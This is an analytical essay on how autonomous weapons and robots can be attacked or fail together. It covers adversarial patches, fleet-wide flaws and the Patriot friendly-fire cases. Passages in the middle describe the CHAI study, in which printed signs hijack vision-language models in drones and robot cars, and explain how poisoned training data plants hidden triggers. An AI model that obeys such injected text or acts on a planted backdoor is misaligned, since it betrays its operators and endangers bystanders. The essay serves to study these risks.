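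If an image has 100,000 pixels and each pixel's weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, changing every pixel by 2% of full brightness can lower the score by 0.02 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 2. An image that scored 1.5, and so counted as a tank, would then score −0.5. A person would hardly see the difference. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.006, because most of the changes would cancel out. This is why a model can cope well with poor images and still fail on one that somebody has deliberately altered.

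For small changes to an image, a real network's scores behave almost as if they were simple sums, with weights that depend on the image. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014. It applies directly to an attacker who can edit the image. An enemy in the field can't reach every pixel and has to use paint or a printed sheet that covers part of the scene, making a large, visible change to a small area.

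### Printed patches seen from the air

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report testing this on three ordinary cars. The detector was YOLOv3, an older model, further trained on overhead pictures of cars. One camera looked down from about 40 metres, and a drone filmed a car park from about 60 metres. The patches were printed paper, either a sheet about 1.2 metres long on the car's roof or strips on the ground around it.

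On the street, the roof patch cut the detector's average confidence that it was seeing a car to between 20% and 34% of normal. The strips had less effect, leaving confidence at 43% and 75% of normal. In the car park, the three results for the roof patch were 21%, 51% and 75%.

These figures measure how far the detector's confidence fell, not how often the attack succeeded. A detector reports an object when its confidence passes a threshold set by the developers, so the effect of a given fall depends on that threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a fall to 34% of normal (about 0.31) hides the car, but a fall to 75% (about 0.68) does not.

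It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the design of the patch. In a digital version of the street test, Woo and Lee pasted patches into the images and measured average precision, a standard score for detectors. A designed patch on the roof cut it from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%. The designed patch had a clear advantage in lowering the detector's confidence, which fell by 73%, compared with 29% for the random pattern. The outdoor tests compared patched cars only with bare ones, so they did not measure the effect of a plain sheet of paper.

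The outdoor measurements may not be new either, since their caption credits an earlier study. The cars were also civilian. A military force might hide its vehicles with camouflage nets or other cover, which requires no knowledge of the model. The test is reasonable evidence that a printed pattern can weaken an aerial detector, but weak evidence of how often one would save a tank from a current weapon.

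Woo and Lee's patches also make a vehicle harder to detect, but don't make it look like something else. An enemy could use them to protect its own vehicles. To make a weapon fire on its own side, the enemy would need a pattern that causes the model to label a friendly vehicle as a target, and would have to get that pattern onto or near the vehicle.

### Distance, angle, weather and other sensors

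A patch is weaker at a distance because it covers fewer pixels in the camera's image, which gives the attacker less room to shift the score. With the same lens, a patch twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. The weaker results in the car park are consistent with this, although the place and some of the cars also differed. Distance may not protect an attack drone for long, because the drone flies towards its target and the patch grows in its view. But the drone takes many pictures on the way, and its software could keep tracking a car that it fails to detect in only a few of them.

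Woo and Lee attribute the ground strips' poor performance to viewing angle. The strips had been the best design in the digital test, lowering confidence by 86%. Outdoors, small placement errors and changes of viewpoint altered how the strips lined up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the vehicle. Cameras also process colour and contrast differently, so a pattern that works on one may be less effective on another.

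Bad weather hampers the attacker but may hamper the weapon more. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light, the roof patch's effect on confidence dropped from 73% to 64%, while the detector's precision on cars without a patch dropped from 56% to 34%. Designing the patch for such weather did not help and mostly reduced its effect on confidence.

A second type of sensor gives the attacker another thing to fool. Printed paper does little to a vehicle's radar echo, and its effect on a heat image doesn't depend on the pattern. How much this helps depends on the weapon's rule for combining sensors. If the weapon attacks only when camera and radar agree, an attacker can hide a target by fooling either one, but must fool both to create a false target. Other sensors also have weaknesses. Researchers have fed false points to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

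### From one model to another

Woo and Lee assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector. An enemy without that knowledge can build the input against a substitute model, and the input often transfers, meaning that it also works on the real detector. Models trained on similar images for the same task tend to draw similar decision boundaries, so a change that crosses one model's boundary may also cross the other's.

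It is much less clear how often this would happen between two weapons. Woo and Lee tested one detector and leave open whether the results hold for others. An enemy that used an untested patch would be risking its vehicles without knowing how often the patch would work.

An attacker who has captured one drone no longer has to guess at the model in identical copies, since the same image will produce the same answer in each. Two drones won't receive exactly the same image, because they approach at different heights and angles, so a patch that works from 80% of viewpoints will sometimes fail. But it should work about equally often against every copy, and the attacker can measure that rate in advance on the captured drone, as Ukraine probably could with the Molniya.

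Retraining reduces the enemy's advantage. Once the owner installs a new version of the model, the enemy must again rely on an attack made for one model working on another, though the old and new versions are likely to be more alike than models from two separate makers.

### Signs that a drone reads as orders

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text that the robot's software turns into actions. The model can read writing in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", tested whether a sign could take over a robot's decisions in this way.

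The team used two models: GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL, whose weights anyone can download. In one task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In another, a drone had to find a particular police car. The third was a driving task based on photographs of real streets. The team also put printed signs in front of a small robot car that should have stopped for an obstacle. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the team tested the signs on images it had not used to design them.

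| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof (simulated images) | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car (simulated images) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving (street photographs) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

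The columns without a sign matter because InternVL often gave the attacker's preferred answer anyway. In the driving task, for example, the sign raised that share by only 18 percentage points. (For finding the police car, the paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5%, but its results show about 92%.)

In one robot test, GPT-4o generated an explanation that included the risk of a collision if the vehicle moved forward, but then gave the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. Burbano and colleagues tested a simulated drone, which always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign but went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the driving task, so people nearby might not understand them.

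The police-car task is the most relevant to weapons. A false marking made the model identify a civilian car as the one it was looking for. If a weapon chose targets by matching them to a written description, an enemy might direct it at something its operators never meant to attack. Soldiers fall for false markings too, but they may question a police label on a sports car.

These results have several limits. No real drone flew in the tests, and the robot-car rates count commands, not collisions, that the models gave in response to photographs. The attacker could query the model beforehand and knew the robot's task and standing instructions. The team used general-purpose models with no extra training against such signs. The paper uses "transferability" to mean that a sign works on new images. The team designed signs for each model and did not report whether one model's signs worked on the other.

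Signs that the team tuned to a single view also worked less reliably on new pictures. In the landing task, their success rate fell from 84% on the pictures used to design them to 48%. Signs designed for many views kept almost all of their effect, so an attacker loses little by not knowing where the drone will come from.

Neither the Lupynis nor the Molniya appears to work this way. Their models learned to recognise kinds of object, and Burbano and colleagues say that written commands don't work on such simpler systems. For weapons that do use vision-language models, better models might not solve the problem, because the team attributes GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better ability to read text. Both models tested date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

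### Tampered training data and hidden triggers

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its answers match the labels on a large set of examples as closely as possible. If an enemy can change enough examples or labels, the model will learn the wrong boundary between categories. For example, labelling many pictures of one type of armoured vehicle as lorries could make a weapon ignore that vehicle. The developers might well catch this, because the model would do badly on any correctly labelled test that included the vehicle.

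A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to catch. The tampered examples all contain a particular mark and carry the label the enemy wants. The model learns to give that label whenever the mark appears and otherwise works normally. Testing it on 10,000 ordinary pictures would not reveal the trigger, because none of them contains the mark. Vignard wrote in 2017 that neural networks are too complex for anyone to trace why they made a decision, so inspecting the model's weights might not expose the trigger either.

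The enemy may be able to do this without breaking into the developers' computers. Many developers start by training their models on public collections of images. Woo and Lee's detector, for instance, was trained first on a general public set and then on a public set of overhead pictures. A trigger planted in the first stage could reach many models, though later training might weaken or erase it. Combat footage gives the enemy another route because it shows the enemy's own vehicles. If an army put the same conspicuous marking on all its tanks for a few months, its opponent's model might come to rely on the marking, and would do worse once the army painted over it.

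The case for worrying about this in weapons is mostly theoretical. Vignard raises the danger but gives no test or incident. An attacker would have to wait for the tampered model to reach the battlefield, and could not be sure that the developers had used the data. But if a trigger did survive, the attacker, unlike one using a printed patch, would have chosen the mark and the wrong answer in advance, and could have picked a mark that friendly vehicles already carry.

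### Provoking a predictable reaction

Behavioural hacking means exploiting a weapon's predictable reactions. It works because autonomous systems do exactly what they are programmed to do and, as Scharre observes, can't depart from that programming when circumstances change.

When jammed, some Russian drones turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) that his unit jams such a drone until it turns back, then stops jamming so that it comes forward again. By repeating this, the unit can keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. The makers presumably added the return rule to save drones that had lost their signal.

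The account comes from one officer, who gives no figures, but it is easier to believe than a claim of full control because the unit only has to trigger a response the drone already has. The advantage may be brief. Russian drones began to avoid the area after the unit set up its equipment, and Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary".

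An enemy can exploit a rule for choosing targets more than a rule for returning home. The drone in the Swedish test flew to the object it ranked most valuable, so an enemy who knew the ranking could set out a decoy of that type. A Harpy attacks radar transmitters, so an enemy could switch on a transmitter beside a hospital. In both cases the weapon would identify the object as its makers intended, so better recognition would not help.

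Making the weapon less predictable would frustrate the enemy, but the owner might no longer be able to predict its choices either. According to Scharre, people can control an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do where they use it and correct it when it goes wrong. They can't correct a fully autonomous weapon in time, so they depend on prediction. A rule that varies in ways only the owner knows could avoid this problem, but only until the enemy captures a drone and reads its software.

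## Why can one flaw affect every copy?

Mechanical parts wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes, so an enemy can learn a lot about the other copies from one captured drone. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do if they began to fail together. A Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so each one can hit at most one wrong target, while a drone with several missiles could hit several.

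### The cost of attacking one more weapon

An exploit takes skill and time to develop, but the attacker can reuse it on any copy with the same flaw. If development costs C and each use costs c, attacking n weapons costs C + cn, or C/n + c per weapon. If C is $2 million and c is $100, attacking one weapon costs $2,000,100, while attacking 1,000 costs $2,100 each. Shooting drones down offers no comparable saving, because each shot costs about the same.

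But the exploit may stop working once an attack is noticed, because the owner's engineers can then look for the flaw and repair it. An enemy therefore has a reason to save the exploit for an important moment and then use it on as many weapons as possible.

Automation can also make exploits easier to develop. Vignard describes a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had to find and repair flaws in seconds instead of months while looking for weaknesses in their opponents. Such tools help a weapon's owner too, but fixes for weapons are slow to test, so attackers might benefit sooner.

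*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the same argument about ordinary computers. It called the dominance of Microsoft Windows a "monoculture", like a farm that grows only one crop. Worms (malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) had spread quickly because the next computer was usually running Windows too. The paper also explained that spare machines protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach the spares as well.

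The trade association that published their report had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. Three years later, Microsoft announced "code-scrambling diversity" to help its next version of Windows resist worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This suggests the company accepted at least part of the report's argument.

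Copies of a single type of weapon may be even more alike than the world's office computers, since a force usually buys them to one specification. Different types of weapon can also share a component. For example, the Molniya and a Russian cruise missile use the same Nvidia module.

### A hypothetical fleet of 1,000

Suppose a force uses 1,000 autonomous weapons, and each day every weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that makes it attack the wrong target. The force will have an average of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure per day, whatever the cause. But the cause affects how much the daily number varies around that average, which is measured by the standard deviation.

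If 1,000 weapons fail independently, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number of daily failures is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.999, so the standard deviation is about 1. Most days would have zero, one or two failures. Ten or more would occur on about one day in nine million.

If one shared flaw causes every failure, either all 1,000 weapons fail or none do. The variance is then 1,000² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999, and the standard deviation is about 32. The table also includes a mixed fleet, in which nine tenths of each weapon's risk is independent and one tenth comes from a shared flaw.

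| Cause of failures | Average per day | Standard deviation | Chance of a day with none | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 1 | 37% | practically zero |
| One tenth shared | 1 | 10 | 41% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 32 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Testing one weapon at a time would show the same failure rate for all three fleets, 1 in 1,000. In daily use, the fleet with the shared flaw would look the safest. It would have about a 69% chance of going a year without a failure, while the fleet with independent faults would have about 365 failures in that time.

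Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" when one shared cause makes many units fail at once. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which had 13 backup generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and set off a tsunami that flooded 12 of the generators. Thirteen generators protect a plant very well against independent breakdowns, but most of these stood on low ground behind the same flood wall.

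### What makes the copies fail together

A flaw in every copy causes a mass failure only if many copies meet the conditions that trigger it at about the same time. This happened by accident to American F-22 fighters in February 2007, on their first overseas deployment. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports that twelve were flying from Hawaii to Japan when the navigation systems of six malfunctioned, and the whole squadron turned back. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that the malfunction occurred as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots restarted their systems, but this did not fix the problem, and tanker aircraft helped them get home. Engineers found the fault within hours, and the Air Force applied the fix to its whole fleet of about 87 F-22s.

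Some retellings exaggerate the failure. Scharre writes that eight jets lost all their computer systems, citing a retired general's remarks on CNN. The general did say "all systems", but he then listed navigation, fuel systems and part of the communications, according to the transcript reproduced in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* (2007). Cole (2007) reported in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* that the Air Force played the event down as "a minor issue". When FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force confirmed only a software problem involving navigation. The news reports do not explain why six of the twelve jets escaped. Perhaps they had not yet crossed the line.

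An accidental fault in the cars of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, was far more widespread but caused incidents much less often. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars, nearly its entire US fleet, after cars drove into motorway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway* (2026)). The US road safety regulator said that every recalled car had the flaw (ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026)), which means there was about one known incident for every 290 cars. The cars came across closed roads at different times and places, so the shared flaw caused scattered incidents instead of one large one.

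An enemy who knew of a similar flaw in a weapon could trigger it in many weapons on the same day, and would probably choose a day when the force depended on them. The hypothetical fleet's 1 in 1,000 chance of failure applies when nobody is trying to cause one. On the day an enemy uses a working exploit, the chance might be close to 1 for each weapon within reach. The owner can't learn how likely such an attack is by testing its weapons for more hours, because that depends on what the enemy has discovered and what it intends.

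Many machines can also fail together because of something outside them. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power (The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). A jammer covering a whole valley would similarly affect many drones at once, even if their software had no flaws.

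### How many weapons an attacker can reach

Even with a working exploit, an attacker does not automatically get the whole fleet. Some weapons may run a different version of the software, others may be out of reach, and the owner may stop the attack partway. The number compromised is

fleet size × share running the flawed version × share of those the attacker can reach × share of those the owner does not stop in time.

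For example, if 80% of the 1,000 weapons run the flawed version, the attacker can reach half of those, and the owner stops half of the attacks, the flaw affects 200 weapons (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The table compares this with two other routes. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Route | Flawed version | Within reach | Not stopped | Weapons compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio transmitter near the front | 80% | 5% | 90% | 36 |
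| Intruder in the command network | 80% | 50% | 50% | 200 |
| Tampered software update | 90% | 80% | 90% | 648 |

(For the tampered update, the column "Flawed version" gives the share of weapons able to run the altered software.)

Any one of these shares can protect the fleet if it is close to zero. The shares can also affect each other. The intruders who attacked the Russian drone-firmware group in 2025 interrupted its updates. An attacker who interrupted a weapon's update chain would delay the repair, which would keep the share of the fleet with the flawed version high.

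An attacker could compromise weapons gradually and still trigger the effects all at once. The attacker might reach a few weapons each week and leave code in them that stays inactive until a set date. But the longer the code is there, the more likely it is that someone will find it or a routine update will erase it.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the error affected only computers that had a recent version of the software, were online during a 78-minute period, and received the update. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the total at 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still widespread because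 many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. The harm to a military would also depend on which weapons an attacker reached, as well as how many.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after those 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were back online (CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024)). Customers could run an older version of the main program as a precaution, but that option did not cover this type of update. CrowdStrike said it had trusted the new update partly because four earlier ones of the same kind had worked.

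Hackers attacked the satellite company Viasat on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They got into the network that managed its home internet modems and sent genuine management commands to many of them at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Large numbers dropped off the network over about 45 minutes, and tens of thousands did not come back, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022).

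Viasat found no evidence of tampering with the modems' software or its update process. The modems failed together because they all accepted commands from the same control network, so removing every flaw from their own code might not have prevented the failure. The same would apply to weapons controlled through a single command system.

The damage stayed within one section of the satellite network. Viasat reported that government customers it managed directly were unaffected. However, *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, lists modems used by Ukraine's military among those that stopped working. Both accounts can be true if the military was using the consumer service.

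In another mass failure, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, and some passengers were stuck inside for up to 90 minutes. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a short piece on a website about curiosities, relays the city police's account. Nobody had publicly explained the failure by 9 April, so it could have been a software fault, a lost connection or an attack. The incident is reasonable evidence that a fleet can stop together, but it is not evidence about hacking.

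The F-22s, the CrowdStrike computers, the modems and the Wuhan taxis all stopped working or lost some functions. No enemy made them do something else. Disabling many machines is probably much easier than controlling them, since an attacker can break a machine without knowing how to operate it.

### Spreading from one robot to another

Four-legged and humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree come closer to a mass takeover, though so far only in demonstrations. In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in the short-range wireless connection of four Unitree models. A nearby attacker could use it to gain full control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The models share software, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). *Cybersecurity AI*, by Mayoral-Vilches,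 Makris and Finisterre (2025), reports that every unit also contains the same secret keys. Anyone who extracted the keys from one robot therefore had them for all the others.

The researchers said an infected robot could find others nearby and infect them without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and a later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), treats the spreading as a possibility. Unitree didn't dispute the flaw, and said on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

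Others have since shown on a small scale that an attack can spread from robot to robot. At a hacking event in Shanghai, a hijacked robot infected a second one that was not connected to any network (OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*). In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published newer flaws in one of Unitree's humanoids and also got one compromised robot to attack another. He used only two robots in the same room, so the test does not show how far an infection would spread (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Unitree fixed a flaw in its online service within about two months, but the flaws in the robot itself will take longer to fix.

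How far an infection spreads depends mainly on how many others each infected machine infects. If the average is 0.5, an outbreak that starts with one machine will reach about two machines in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) and die out. If each infects two more, the total passes 1,000 after nine rounds, provided enough machines are within range. Robots in a warehouse might stay close together for months. Attack drones that fly separately and explode within the hour would have few chances to infect one another in flight, though they might have more while in storage with their radios on.

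This matters for weapons without a control link because they may still have a short-range radio for setup or for communicating with others in their group.

### Do people make the same mistake at the same time?

Scharre contrasts identical machines with soldiers, who differ from one another. He writes that one person's mistake can kill many people, but that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way". If he is right, replacing soldiers with copies of one program removes a natural protection against mass error.

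But soldiers' mistakes are also correlated, because soldiers share training, doctrine and orders. If headquarters wrongly reports that all friendly units have left a valley, a hundred crews might fire on the vehicles still there, each for a sensible reason. Different mistakes can also combine to cause a disaster. In Scharre's own account of the Patriot shootdowns, an Army investigation criticised a shared human weakness, a culture of "trusting the system without question".

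The earlier arithmetic shows how little similarity it takes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members of a force, where 0 means that their failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. With N members who each have a chance p of failing, the variance of the number of failures is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 1,000 soldiers with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors gives a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 32 for a fleet with one shared flaw and about 1 for independent mistakes. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and Scharre does not measure how similar soldiers' errors are. The true correlation probably varies a great deal, from low when each crew relies on what it sees to high when all crews rely on one report.

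Copies of a program don't always fail together either, because they encounter different scenes, as the scattered Waymo incidents show. The difference between people and machines is therefore one of degree. It may be smaller still for semi-autonomous weapons, where people approve targets that a shared model has selected. If a flaw makes the model label 1,000 friendly vehicles as hostile, operators who catch half of the errors will approve 500 attacks, while operators who have learned to trust the label and catch only 5% will approve 950.

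Scharre also argues that people can ignore orders that make no sense, such as a radio message telling them to attack their own side. This helps against crude tricks, but a false order to shell a particular hill would look much like a genuine one. A programmer can build in some of the same caution, such as a rule against attacking any target inside the force's own base. Such rules would cover only the dangers the programmer had foreseen, and a false position signal might defeat this one.

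Differences between human crews probably do more to limit a mass error than to prevent it. Some crews will hesitate, and one may recognise the burning vehicles as friendly and radio the others to stop. Autonomous drones with no communication links would keep attacking, because none could receive a warning about another's mistake.

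## Could a compromised force really fire on its own side?

According to Scharre, the damage a failing weapon could do depends on several factors. The warhead and the type of target determine the harm from one wrong attack. The weapon's ammunition limits how many attacks it can make, and its rate of attack determines how fast it makes them. Its range and endurance affect how many wrong targets it can find. The damage also depends on how long it takes someone to intervene, which includes the time needed to notice the failure, work out what to do and get a command through.

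A weapon that carries A missiles, attacks r targets per minute and fails for t minutes will make A or r × t wrong attacks, whichever is smaller, as long as it finds enough targets. This number does not depend on how likely the weapon is to fail, so an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still be capable of more damage when it does.

### The same faulty seeker in four weapons

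Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars. Two of them, the HARM missile and the Harpy, exist, and the other two are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same seeker, the part that detects and recognises a radar. That seeker might mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time in the air | Wrong attacks by one weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
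| HARM missile | A person, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One, close to the intended target |
| Harpy | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One, anywhere in a wide area |
| Semi-autonomous drone | A person, before each shot | Hours | One, if the person then refuses further shots |
| Fully autonomous drone | The weapon | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A HARM searches only a small area for a short time, so it could hit a friendly radar only if one were in that area during that time. A Harpy has much longer to find one. After the first mistake, the operators can stop launching either weapon, but they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. If they had been launching ten an hour, up to 25 could still be searching.

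The comparison is convincing about the fully autonomous drone, but it may understate the risk from the semi-autonomous one. Scharre assumes that the operator gets enough information to make a real decision, such as a picture of the target and its surroundings. An operator who saw only the seeker's label would have nothing to check it against and might approve every wrong target. The semi-autonomous drone would then do almost as much damage as the autonomous one.

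### A hypothetical fleet of 100 drones

The number of wrong attacks depends on how quickly someone intervenes. Suppose a force has 100 autonomous drones with six missiles each, and a shared flaw makes all of them treat friendly vehicles as targets. If each drone attacks once every ten minutes, the fleet makes ten wrong attacks a minute until someone stops it or its 600 missiles are gone.

| Time until someone stops the fleet | Wrong attacks |
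|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 |
| 10 minutes | 100 |
| 30 minutes | 300 |
| 1 hour | 600 |
| 3 hours | 600 |

Stopping the fleet a minute sooner prevents ten attacks during the first hour, after which its missiles are gone. If each drone attacked once a minute instead, the fleet would use up its missiles in six minutes, and a supervisor who needed ten minutes to react would prevent no attacks. Scharre makes the same point about a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where an inattentive passenger who can grab the wheel has only "the illusion of control".

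The example is a worst case, since it assumes that every drone fails at once and always has a friendly vehicle within reach.

### What an attacker would have to achieve

For hacking to cause mass fratricide, the weapons must fail to tell friends from enemies, and friendly forces must be within range. The attack must also affect many weapons at about the same time, and their owner must have no quick way to stop them.

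Military aircraft identify themselves with "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment. A radar station sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't prove that it is hostile, because its equipment may be broken. An attacker could therefore endanger friendly aircraft by blocking the replies or making the weapon ignore them. Some drones may have no such check. With quadcopters like those Kokhanovskyy described, an attacker would only have to move the boundary of the search area.

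The danger to friendly forces depends on the weapon's job. A short-range drone that flies towards the enemy soon has no friendly forces in range, and a weapon that attacks only radars is little danger to infantry. Air-defence weapons are more worrying because they are stationed among their own forces and friendly aircraft regularly fly overhead.

Mass fratricide is very unlikely to happen by coincidence, but it could follow from a single deep break-in. If each of the four conditions had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being met, all four would be met in about 1 attempt out of 10,000. They are not independent, however, because an attacker who could rewrite the software of a whole fleet might remove the check for friendly forces, make the weapons ignore orders to stop, and set them all to fail at the same time. The attacker would then only have to wait until friendly forces were nearby.

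Even after such a break-in, redirecting the fleet would be harder than disabling it. To redirect a drone, the attacker must keep its navigation, recognition and firing systems working while changing what they do, usually without a chance to rehearse on the real fleet. If redirection took five changes and each independently had an 80% chance of working, all five would work in about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). Many of the failed attempts would still disable the drone.

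Autonomy makes it easier to turn drones on their own side, because the attacker doesn't need a pilot's skill and might only have to remove one restriction. But the attacker could not be sure whom the drones would hit, and they might hit the attacker's own troops. An enemy who mainly wants the drones out of the way has good reason to disable them instead.

An intermediate outcome is also possible. Scharre, crediting the idea to John Borrie, compares an autonomous weapon that no longer obeys commands to a "mad guard dog". Even if it never attacked anyone, its owner would have to keep people out of the area it could reach, as if that area were mined.

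### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented cases of a highly automated weapon killing people on its own side involve the Patriot missile system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's task was to intercept ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, such as HARM, which home in on radars.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. (Scharre dates this to 24 March.) Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a long chain of causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types sold around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent happened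 to meet them. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's IFF signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A simpler, unencrypted IFF code might have identified it, but nobody had loaded the code into the battery's equipment.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and they approved the launch. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

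A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile destroyed the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley, who worked with the system for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist, describes the events in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so any launcher that became ready would fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor was searching for a missile that did not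 exist and found the F/A-18 instead.

In Central Command's version, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Patriot radars working close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft, which might explain the discrepancy, since the jet might have caused the false track. Scharre writes that Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor hit the jet.

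The Central Command summary adds that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But both batteries used the same type of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

These were 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18%. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles, and a Defense Science Board (2005) task force judged that eight of those interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. Some accounts give 3 friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements because they include the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired on the Patriot.

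The error rate is much lower when measured against the opportunities for error. The task force counted about 60 batteries and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, and estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. (The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 54 batteries.) With that many observations, even a very accurate weapon can shoot down aircraft from its own side. If there were two million observations, each with a one in a million chance of a wrong shot, the expected number of shootdowns would be two, and the chance of at least one would be about 86%.

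The task force thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. The encrypted IFF system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Crews had also lost some of the skills needed to track other aircraft because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

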